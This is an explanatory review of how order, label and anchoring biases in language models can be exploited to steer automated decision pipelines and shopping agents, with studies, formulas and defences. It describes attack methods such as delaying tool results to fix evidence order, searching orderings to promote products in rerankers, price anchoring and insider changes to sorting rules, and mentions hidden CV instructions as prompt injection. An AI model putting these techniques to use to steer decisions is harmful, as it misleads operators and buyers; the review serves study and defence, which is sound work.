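# Exploiting position, label and anchoring biases in language models to steer automated decisions, and the defences

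## Who controls the order, labels and numbers a model sees

Companies now use language models to make choices as well as to write. A company might, for example, leave its routine purchasing to a model, which receives two offers for printer paper, nearly identical in price, quality and delivery time, and has to pick one. Someone else has already decided which offer comes first, which is labelled A, and whether a price from an unrelated contract appears above them both. None of this affects which paper is the better buy, but in experiments on many models, order, letters and nearby numbers have all changed the answer. Whoever controls them therefore has some influence over who makes the sale.

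### How a list of options becomes a decision

A decision pipeline is software in which a language model's choice, score or estimate triggers an action with little or no human review. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes to a company to say they were charged twice and want a refund. The support system must work out which team should handle the message and how urgent it is. The software lists the possible teams and gives each one an option label, which is a letter, number or identifier such as "A" or "Candidate 2". It then combines this list with the message and any background data it holds into one prompt, the text that the model receives. The model gives each option a probability, and the software forwards the message to the most probable team.

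Several companies now sell this step as a service. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) lists the typical uses as classifying an input, routing a request and choosing an agent's next action. Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, announced a Google counterpart that evaluates 1,000 questions in one pass. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, notes that OpenAI's service takes the same three types of question as Jev, an earlier rival. The model can be asked to answer yes or no, choose among options, or give a score. Order and labels matter most when it chooses among options, while stray numbers matter most when it gives a score.

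Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, identify a weakness in this arrangement. An upstream program sets the order of the options, which can vary between calls, and downstream programs act on the model's decision without human review. Some pipelines do include human review for certain cases. *Cortex AI Functions*, the documentation for the data company Snowflake's decision service, suggests using the model's probabilities to send each case to automated action, human review or a fallback. This precaution is sensible, but bias distorts the probabilities it relies on. If the threshold for automatic action is 60%, a bias that raises an option from 50% to 62% also makes the case skip human review.

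### Label bias, position bias and anchoring

Label bias is a preference for an option because of its label, regardless of its content. Position bias is a preference for an option because of where it appears in the prompt, list or page. It is called primacy when it favours the first option and recency when it favours the last. Label and position bias are easy to confuse because option A also comes first in an ordinary list, so experimenters have to vary letters and positions separately to tell them apart. Moafi and Vashagh (2026) did this in *ChronosAttack* while studying how the order of evidence affects a model's decision. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, part of the apparent order effect followed the option letter instead.

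An anchor is a number or earlier verdict in the prompt that pulls the model's judgement towards it. Researchers usually test for anchoring by asking for the same estimate twice, once with a high number in the prompt and once with a low one, to see whether the answers shift towards the anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites several earlier studies that found this effect in OpenAI's models. An earlier score may be real evidence, in which case a model can reasonably give it some weight. A model is biased when it gives such a score too much weight, or gives any weight to an irrelevant number.

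### The difference from prompt injection and from lying

Prompt injection means hiding instructions to the model in content it reads, as when a job applicant puts invisible text in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first. Someone who exploits position bias gives the model no instruction. In Moafi and Vashagh's attack, an agent (a language model that can call other programs, or tools) requests several reports at once, and the attacker only delays some of them so that they reach the model in a chosen order. Every report is genuine and complete, so a check for tampering with the contents will pass. Defences against prompt injection look for a malicious input to isolate, and Moafi and Vashagh note that none of those they reviewed constrains the order in which authentic results arrive.

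The attacker also does not have to lie. A paper merchant who describes ordinary paper as recycled makes a false claim that the buyer can check, but a platform that lists this merchant first makes no claim. An anchor can be a lie, such as an invented "list price", or it can be true, such as the actual price of a different product.

### Who holds which lever

The platform or operator that runs the pipeline has the most control, because its software writes the prompt and sets the sorting rule, the labels and the layout. It also has a record of every decision, so if it shuffles the options some of the time, it can find the direction of the model's bias from its logs. A customer of a shared service may also control the order. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) consider a service that ranks whatever list of candidates a client sends. The client tries a limited number of orderings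 and keeps the one that produces the ranking it likes best, without needing to know how the model works internally.

A seller or job applicant usually cannot choose a place in the list, but does control the text, the price and the time of submission. If the buyer lists bids as they arrive, a seller can influence position by choosing when to submit. This requires knowing both the sorting rule and the model's bias, which is hard for an outsider. Price is a more direct means of influence, since an opening price can serve as an anchor. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told seller agents to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations. They found that it influenced the models, though models that reason at length before answering were less prone to it.

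Wording is what sellers are most used to changing, and it has the least to do with the three biases. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant one product's features and its competitors' market shares, and told it to rewrite the product's description without inventing anything. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was buying, but three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. This is honest marketing aimed at an AI buyer, and it mainly shows that sellers can learn what a model responds to.

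An upstream component is any program whose output goes into the prompt, such as a search tool or a model that gives applicants a first score. That score may anchor the next model's judgement, and a component's timing may affect the order in which the next model sees results. Whoever controls the component doesn't need to see the final prompt. Moafi and Vashagh's attacker only needs to be able to slow tools down, for instance by overloading a disk or processor the tools use. They tested one attacker who knew only the tools and the options and fixed an order in advance, and another who could try different orders, watch the agent's decisions and keep the order that worked best.

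Finally, an insider, such as an employee who maintains the prompt template, can combine several of these methods. They know which model is running, can test changes in private and can present a new sorting rule as routine maintenance. This case is hypothetical, but it would be hard to detect from the prompts alone, because they show the order of a list but not the reason for it.

### Bias by accident and bias on purpose

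Researchers have measured accidental bias well. Liu and colleagues tested ten current decision models on difficult knowledge questions and counted an answer as robust only if it was correct under every ordering they tried. By that standard, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy. More capable models also show this bias. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original research proposal from a version with a planted flaw, and they often chose the original in one order but not in the other.

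There is much less evidence on deliberate exploitation. Zhang and colleagues tested rerankers, models that sort a list of candidates, on sets of 25 products or films. In each set they chose a target item in which the user had no recorded interest, then tried 50 random orderings. In the worst case, with books sold on Amazon, 57% of all targets normally ranked outside the top five but could be moved into it by reordering alone. For one model on film recommendations, the figure was 12%. The researchers had trained these models for the task, and all were fairly small open models with at most 14 billion parameters. In the film experiment, the best ordering improved a target's rank by only 3.3 places on average, so many of the promoted items were probably already close to the top five.

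Moafi and Vashagh tested larger commercial models, but on six invented decisions with no correct answer. They replayed the reports in different orders without delaying any live tool, so they did not test whether an attacker could cause the necessary delays in a running system. Together with the simulated negotiations of Takenami and colleagues, these experiments show that deliberate steering can work on a model, but none of them involved a live commercial pipeline.

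### When a bias is worth exploiting

A model whose answers change with the order of the options is unreliable, but an attacker can't necessarily exploit it. Moafi and Vashagh distinguish order sensitivity, where the decision depends on the order, from steering, where someone can push the decision towards a chosen option. Steering is possible only if the bias has a predictable direction, the attacker controls the order, label or number that triggers it, and the decision is close enough for the bias to change it.

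Of these, the direction of a bias is the hardest to predict. In a decision about cloud backup, the same order of reports raised the target's selection share (the fraction of repeated trials in which the model chooses it) from 0% to 83% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but cut it from 100% to 7% with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Updates can also reverse a bias. Allouah and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of a shopping page, while the official release favoured the top row. This unpredictability matters less to an attacker who can test different orders on the model. In a decision about tree planting, the order that Moafi and Vashagh had fixed in advance had no effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, a model related to Sol, but an order found by search raised the target's share from 0% to 60% in new trials.

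How close a decision must be depends on the size of the bias, and a simple model makes the relation clear. Suppose there are two options. Let *d* be the merit gap, that is, how much better option 1 is than option 2 by the model's own weighing of price, quality and so on, and let *b* be the bias in favour of whatever stands first. Then:

P(model chooses option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* + *b*)))

Both quantities are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities. The formula is the two-option case of the conditional logit, a standard economic model of consumer choice. Allouah and colleagues fitted this model to the purchases of AI shopping agents, with terms for position, price and ratings. They estimated that the top row's advantage over the bottom row ranged from 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.22 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so a bias of 0.5 is realistic.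 If option 1 moves to second place, the bias works against it and *b* becomes −0.5.

| Merit gap *d* | No bias | Option 1 listed first | Option 1 listed second | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 62.2% | 19.5 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 10.7 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 4.7 points |

A tie thus becomes a 62% chance for whichever option is listed first, while an option that would win 95.3% of the time anyway gains less than two points. The bias therefore matters most in near ties, where the options differ little in merit. Many pipelines strengthen the effect by always taking the more probable option, so an option at 62% wins every time. In these pipelines, with *b* at 0.5, order decides the outcome whenever the unbiased probability is between 38% and 62%, and has no effect outside that range.

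In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) partly tested this argument. They had 17 models choose between two products with equal customer ratings, then between the same pairs with prices made equal as well. For 14 of the models, viewing order had a larger effect once prices were equal, although some of the changes were small. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect rose from about 11 points to 47, in favour of the product viewed second. For Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 38 points to 24. People choosing between products that differed in price and rating showed an order effect of 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

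Some biases are large enough to change decisions that aren't close. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, favoured the product it viewed first by 93 points when ratings and prices matched, which corresponds to a *b* of about 3.3. By the formula above, a bias of that size would raise an option's chance of being chosen from 10% to roughly 75%. Moafi and Vashagh found an even stronger effect in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in the tree-planting decision. The model never chose the programme favoured by the equity report when that report came first, but chose it in all 30 trials when the report came last.

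## Why models prefer certain labels and positions

The bias *b* in the formula above can combine a preference for the letter A with a preference for the first position. The two preferences have different causes, so one can be strong where the other is weak, and they can even favour different options.

### How a letter gets a head start

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a prompt lists offers A and B and ends with "Answer:", the software can compare the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" and choose the offer with the more probable letter. But both letters also appeared in many kinds of text during training, so the model may assign one a higher probability even when the offers are equally good.

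Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, described this head start as a prior, a probability for each label that does not depend on what the option says. In their model, the answer combines the prior with the model's belief about the content:

P(label *i*) ∝ prior(label *i*) × belief(content *i*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the products must be rescaled to give probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the belief favours offer B by 55% to 45%, while the prior favours the letter A by 60% to 40%. The products are 0.27 for A and 0.22 for B, which gives A a probability of 55% after rescaling. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the prior acts just like *b* in the earlier formula, with a value of about 0.4.

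A model may choose an option before it settles on a letter, even though the prior is independent of the content. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, the classifiers could already identify the winning option's position in the list. When the researchers reassigned the letters and left the options in place, the early state still revealed the winning option but not its new letter, which became readable only in the late layers, close to the answer. The models thus seem to choose an option by its content and then look up its letter, and a preference for certain letters could plausibly enter at this second step.

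*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) distinguishes attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that copy an option's letter into the answer from heads that select the option's content. In models that answer questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that the copying heads separate the labels in some sets more sharply than in others, and that accuracy is higher with those sets. Whoever chooses the labels therefore influences the decision even before assigning them to options.

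The reason a given model prefers a particular letter is less clear. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the training data interact with the model's size and training settings. Uneven data could favour a letter if, for example, C is the correct answer more often than D in the exams used for training, but they found no consistent preference across Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data. An attacker therefore has to measure a model's preference and can't infer it from related models. They also found that a model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects, so a measurement on harmless questions may carry over to a real decision.

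One way to measure the preference is to use prompts with no meaningful content. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, sent models many such prompts and recorded which slot they picked. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, used nonsense questions and found that some models relied on the label, others on the position or on the pattern of correct answers in the examples they had been given, and some on a mixture. "Yes" and "no" are also labels, and *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" in all the models it covers.

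### How a position gets a head start

Most language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's internal state by mixing in information from other tokens. Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Every token in the prompt can therefore influence the model's output, but earlier tokens can also influence more of the prompt.

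This asymmetry grows with every layer. In a three-token prompt where each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the third token's state after one layer comes equally from all three tokens. The second token's state by then comes half from the first token, so in the next layer the third token draws on the first both directly and through the second. The table shows where the third token's state comes from.

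| Source | One layer | Two layers | Two layers, each keeping half of the old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 33% | 61% | 32% |
| Second token | 33% | 28% | 24% |
| Third token | 33% | 11% | 44% |

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the general result for attention-only networks. As layers are added, the first token's share approaches 100% and the shares of all the others shrink exponentially, whatever the tokens mean. Letting each token attend only to a window of recent tokens slows this but does not stop it.

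Position encodings pull the other way. They tell the model where each token stands, and the common types also reduce the attention that a token pays to distant ones. This favours the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. For one such encoding, Wu and colleagues showed that after *t* layers the influence of a token *x* places back is roughly proportional to

C(*t* + *x*, *x*) × exp(−*mx*)

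Here *m* is the strength of the encoding. The first factor, a binomial coefficient, counts the routes information can take through the layers. It grows with distance, while the second factor shrinks. Their product peaks at about *x* = *t* / (exp(*m*) − 1). In a model with 32 layers, the peak is about 49 tokens back if *m* is 0.5 and about 19 if *m* is 1. The peak therefore shifts towards earlier text as layers are added and towards later text as the encoding gets stronger.

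Real models do not collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains it by residual connections, through which each layer adds its update to a token's old state instead of replacing it. With residual connections, shown in the last column of the table, the third token contributes most to its own state, the first comes next, and the middle one contributes least. This U-shape matches a known weakness of language models, which often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

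Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much of its input each layer keeps in ten pretrained models with up to 176 billion parameters. They compared the predicted influence of each position with the measured influence on three collections of text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average discrepancy was 0.09 when the theory included residual connections and 0.62 when it did not. They also strengthened or weakened attention in six of the models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the resulting shift in all 24 comparisons.

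Training data can add a position bias or reinforce the one that the architecture creates. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to retrieve an item from a list. In one version, the right item was always first or last, and networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. This dip did not appear when the right item was equally likely to be anywhere. The same can happen in models built for decisions. *Maya a1* (2026) examines Laya, a model that scores each option without generating a letter. By default, Laya's training scripts present the options in the order the question lists them, and the model can learn a position prior from this, according to a note in the code.

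The theory explains why order matters, but it does not predict which of two offers will win. It describes how strongly each token influences the model's next word, and an offer whose words have more influence may lose because of it, for example if those words describe a defect. This may partly explain why models with similar architectures favour opposite ends of a list, as GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the product choices described earlier.

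### Moving the letters and the offers separately

To tell the two biases apart, an experimenter can take two offers, X and Y, and first swap their letters while the offers stay in place, then swap their places while each keeps its letter. Let *d* be X's lead in merit, *l* the bias towards the letter A and *p* the bias towards the first place, all in log-odds. The last column gives X's selection share if the offers are equally good, *l* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.2.

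| Arrangement | First line | Second line | Log-odds of choosing X | Share of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A: X | B: Y | *d* + *l* + *p* | 69% |
| Only the letters move | B: X | A: Y | *d* − *l* + *p* | 40% |
| Only the places move | B: Y | A: X | *d* + *l* − *p* | 60% |
| Ordinary swap | A: Y | B: X | *d* − *l* − *p* | 31% |

Moving the letters alone lowers X's share by 29 percentage points and moving the places alone lowers it by 9, so in this example the letter matters more. An ordinary swap test would show only the combined effect. It can also miss the biases entirely. If *l* were 0.5 and *p* were −0.5, they would cancel out and X would get 50% before and after the swap. Someone who changed only the letters could still lower X's share from 50% to 27%.

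The model assumes that the two biases are additive, which may not hold in practice. Putting B above A also makes the prompt odd, so the test disturbs the behaviour it is meant to measure. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters this way, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a set of exam questions fell from 67.2% to 63.9%.

### The diagnosis of 2023 and later tests

Zheng and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind, testing 20 models on three sets of questions. They began by moving all the correct answers to the same position. On MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Llama-30B's accuracy was 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. GPT-3.5 did best with C, at 74.2%, and worst with D, at 60.9%.

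To find the cause of the bias, Zheng and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt. One shuffled the letters, so that a letter no longer indicated a place in the list. The other removed the letters and had the model choose among the contents of the options directly. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the four letters, which is zero if the model does equally well wherever the correct answer appears. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the bias was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. On a set of school science questions, the figures were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. Because the bias largely followed the letters and was much smaller without them, they concluded that label preference was a primary cause.

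Position preference was less regular. Without letters, GPT-3.5 and Llama-13B showed hardly any bias, but Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still showed a pronounced one. In Llama-2-70B, the imbalance increased slightly on two of the three question sets, which suggests that label and position bias had partly cancelled each other out. However, some of the improvement may come from the change in how the models answered. Without letters, GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, and the researchers scored the open models by the probability of the option's full text.

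Later tests do not always find that labels affect a model's choices more than positions do. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026, a different group) moved letters and positions separately for Llama-3.1-8B. When the model had to pick the better of two answers on JudgeBench, it kept its choice in 79.0% of cases when only the letters moved and 45.5% when only the positions moved. On another set of paired answers, moving the letters had a slightly larger effect: the model kept its choice in 62.8% of cases, compared with 66.9% when the positions moved. The researchers had already retrained the model to resist both biases, so these figures measure the bias that remained and provide little evidence about untreated models.

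Jeong and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku with and without option labels, and with the options in fixed and random order. Randomizing the order evened out the model's choices more than removing the labels did. But when they did both, its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, about what guessing among four options would give. The model had evidently stopped doing the task in any useful sense, so this experiment is weak evidence about which bias matters more.

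### What has changed in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on much larger models, again moving every correct answer to the same slot. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst slots. "Step by step" means the prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, after five examples | Step by step | Step by step, in Chinese |
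|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering generally had smaller gaps. Li and colleagues call models trained to reason at length "nearly immune", based mainly on a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. But GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, so a good result in English guarantees little about other languages. Letters and positions always changed together, so we can't tell from the study which of the two caused the remaining gaps.

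There is also a reason to doubt the immunity itself. The gap shows whether a model's errors lean towards certain slots, but answers can change with the order without leaning anywhere. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separated the two effects. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once in each slot, and proved that

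unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the option letters. A flip rate of 40% with a skew of 0.05 produces the same overall unevenness as a flip rate of 10% with a skew of 0.2, but order affects four times as many questions in the first case.

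Across 41 open models and 12 sets of questions, flips were most common where accuracy was low. Within a set, they clustered on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, which matches the near-tie effect in the formula. On questions with four options, the flipped answers skewed towards the letters that the label prior favoured. An attacker can use the flip rate to estimate how many decisions the order can change, and the skew to judge whether one fixed trick will push them in the same direction.

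Reasoning can reduce a model's preference for certain letters without making its answers much less sensitive to the order of the options. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), asking a Llama model to reason cut its imbalance across letters from 5.56 points to 0.81, but the rate at which its answers flipped only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%. An attacker would thus gain little from always putting the target under the letter A with this model, but searching for an order that favours the target could still work. GPT and Claude models flipped less often.

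Exam questions may also make strong models look steadier than they would be when making a purchase. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's test of four commercial models, which could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, models make too few errors for a bias to show. Ok and colleagues similarly calculate that a model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. This limit doesn't apply when a model chooses between two equally good offers of printer paper, because neither answer is wrong.

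### Reading the first token or the written answer

A pipeline can get a decision from a model in two ways. It can pick the label whose token has the highest probability at the start of the answer, which is fast and also gives a measure of confidence, or it can let the model write its answer and extract the choice from the text. The two methods often give different results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared them on four small open models told to reply with a single letter. The methods disagreed in 10.2% of cases for Mistral-7B and 56.8% for Google's Gemma-7B.

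Part of the explanation is how models begin their replies. Gemma usually began with the word "Answer", so the first-token probabilities reflected how it would open the sentence, and the answer letter came later. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes a subtler failure, in which the reply begins "A possible answer could be C" and the first token matches a valid label but is only an article. Newer models can assign very high probability to their opening words for reasons that have little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on one opening token in mathematics problems, although it solves them about as often when forced to start with another.

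Wang and colleagues found that the written answer was steadier than the first token where the two disagreed. They reshuffled the options repeatedly and measured how much the answers varied, with 0 meaning that the answer never changed. Gemma-7B scored 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by written answer. Mistral-7B, whose replies normally started with the option letter, scored 0.52 by both methods. Writing out the reasoning can help further. Before any retraining, the Llama-3.1-8B model used by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues kept its choice between two answers after their order was swapped in 25.2% of cases when it answered directly and in 68.2% when it reasoned first.

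A pipeline that reads the first token is probably easier for an attacker to exploit, because the label prior acts directly on the number that decides the outcome. Access to log-probabilities also helps. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the answer labels. An attacker with this access can estimate the bias on a given decision from one call per arrangement and see which decisions are near ties. Without it, they have to count the model's choices over repeated trials, and telling a 62% share from an even split takes roughly 130 trials. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, they also have to vary the wording between trials.

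An auditor can use the same probabilities to find the decisions that reordering or relabelling the options would change, but must test the answer in the form the pipeline reads. A model may look steady to an auditor who reads its replies in a chat window, while the company's software takes the first token from the same model and gets a different decision.

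## List position when AI agents shop

Researchers have studied position bias in shopping in particular detail, partly because they can measure it in money. The price-equivalent of a good position is the price increase that would cancel out its advantage. Estimates range from about 1% to more than 100%. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, but much of it depends on how similar the products are.

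### Eight products on one page

Allouah and colleagues built ACES, a mock online shop where they control everything on the page. An AI agent opens the shop, searches for a type of product, takes a screenshot of the results and puts one item in the cart. The results show eight products in two rows of four, and there are no further pages to visit, so the experiment isolates the final choice. The products are real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The prompt asks the agent to choose something that would suit a typical person.

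For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomizing the order of the products and their prices, ratings and review counts. Some products also received a badge: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the platform) or a notice that only a few were left. Because the order was random, any tendency to buy from one part of the page must come from the position itself.

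Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit, the model whose two-option form appeared earlier. It gives each product a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

score = slot + badge + *β* × ln(price) + terms for rating, reviews and the product itself

P(agent chooses product *j*) = exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score. Compared with the fourth column, the first column subtracts 0.297, the second adds 0.557 and the third adds 0.416. If all eight products are identical, only position affects the scores, and each product's chance of being chosen is proportional to exp(score). The bottom-right product has a score of 0, and exp(0) is 1. The product in the second column of the top row has a score of 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and exp(1.781) is 5.94. The eight values add up to 22.0,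 so Claude would choose the bottom-right product 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row 27% of the time. It would choose the top-left product 11.5% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from an unbiased buyer.

The same calculation for all three models gives these shares for identical products:

| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
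| Top row, column 1 | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favour the top row, but they favour different columns. The top-left corner is by far the best position for a product when the agent runs on GPT-4.1, but a mediocre one with the other two models. A platform that wants to promote a product therefore has to know which model the shopping agent uses.

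The model also gives the price increase that would cancel out the benefit of a better slot. If a slot adds *x* to the score, that increase is exp(*x* / |*β*|) − 1. Claude's price coefficient *β* is −1.623 and the top row adds 1.224, so the increase is exp(1.224 / 1.623) − 1, or 113%. It is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude, moving up a row is worth about as much as a quarter of a star in the customer rating.

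These percentages suggest a large effect, but they aren't a reliable guide to how much a seller could raise prices. The random price changes were mostly within about a third of the original price, and only about one price in a hundred doubled, so 113% extrapolates well beyond most of the data. The researchers also left out reasoning models and switched off optional reasoning in Claude and Gemini, because shopping agents need to respond quickly. The numbers come from the October 2025 version of the paper, which Allouah and colleagues revised that December under a new subtitle.

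### Text lists, instructions and rewritten titles

To test whether the preference for the top row came from how the models read images, Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a ranked list in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Position still affected the models' choices. Using a fitted statistical model, the researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first of eight identical products about 30% of the time and the last about 4%, compared with 27% and 9% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third position, although they ran only a fifth as many trials with it.

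They also told the agents not to be influenced by a product's position. With screenshots, this lowered Claude's top-row advantage from 1.25 to 1.04 and GPT-4.1's from 1.08 to 0.98, but neither change was statistically significant. Gemini's advantage fell from 0.66 to 0.42, which was significant but left most of the bias in place. With text lists, the instruction lowered GPT-4.1's advantage for the first position from 1.08 to 0.74 and hardly affected Claude's.

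Adding one more sentence, "The user is price sensitive", worked much better. It multiplied the price coefficients by three to six and roughly halved the top-row advantage for Claude and GPT-4.1. Together, these changes cut the price-equivalent of the top row from 105% to 11% for Claude and from 97% to 7% for GPT-4.1. Gemini came to favour the bottom row slightly. Buyers can therefore limit the value of a favourable position by telling the agent their priorities, even though telling it to ignore position achieves little.

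Sellers can respond by rewriting their product text. In one of the more successful rewrites, GPT-4.1 revised the title of a leather desk pad so that "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" came near the front. The product's share rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer and by 5.3 points when Claude was. The 2-point rise with Gemini was not significant. On average, though, rewriting gains much less than a better position. For Claude, the average rewrite added 2.7 points, while moving one of eight identical products from an average bottom-row slot to an average top-row slot would add about 14 points.

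### Measuring the price of the first slot directly

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured price-equivalents by raising a product's price until the agent stopped choosing it. They mainly studied cues, which are single sentences that a seller can add to a product's description. Earlier studies usually reported how often a cue wins, but that measure can't distinguish between cues that win nearly every time. At equal prices, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose a pair of headphones in 100% of trials when the description said it was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers, and in 99% when the added sentence said only that each unit had a printed serial number. The serial number sentence stopped winning at a price premium of about 2%, and the best-seller claim at 13%.

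For each cue, the researchers took pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added the cue to one of them. They raised that product's price in steps from 0% to 26%, repeating each comparison 24 times. The product with the cue came first in half of the trials, and each product in a pair carried the cue equally often. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the agent chooses the product with the cue at a premium *g*, then

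price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ 1/2

The tests used only certain premiums, so the researchers estimated where the share crossed one half by drawing a straight line between the results at the two nearest premiums. The main audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials, with headphones and coffee machines as the products.

To measure how large a price increase the first position could offset, they removed the cues, showed two identical products and raised the price of the first. The right-hand column below shows how often each model chose the more expensive product when the price difference was 10%, averaged over both orders.

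| Model | Price-equivalent of the first slot | Chose the dearer product at +10% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 35% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | over 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | over 80% | 50% |

At equal prices, every model chose the first product almost every time. The models differed in how readily they switched to a cheaper one. GPT-4o switched at the smallest premium tested, 2%, so its figure of 1.0% means somewhere between 0 and 2%. Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B barely reacted to price. Llama-3.1-8B's 50% arose because the model nearly always chose the first product, which was the more expensive one half the time, so it isn't evidence of indifference.

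### Why one study finds 1% and another finds 100%

The top row was worth 113% of the price for Claude Sonnet 4, while the first slot was worth 1.2% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This gap is striking, even though the two studies tested different models and choosing between two products differs from choosing among eight. Both figures can be right, because a price-equivalent is the effect of position divided by the buyer's sensitivity to price, and that sensitivity depends heavily on what else differs between the products.

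Another test in ACES shows this within a single model. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight identical products, one of which was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the cheaper one in 0.5% of trials, and GPT-4.1 failed in 9.3%. Yet the logit fitted to varied products would predict that Claude chooses the cheaper item 12.7% of the time, barely above chance. The fitted price coefficient describes how Claude weighs price against ratings, reviews and brands, but when only price differs, Claude almost always chooses the cheaper product, even if the saving is tiny.

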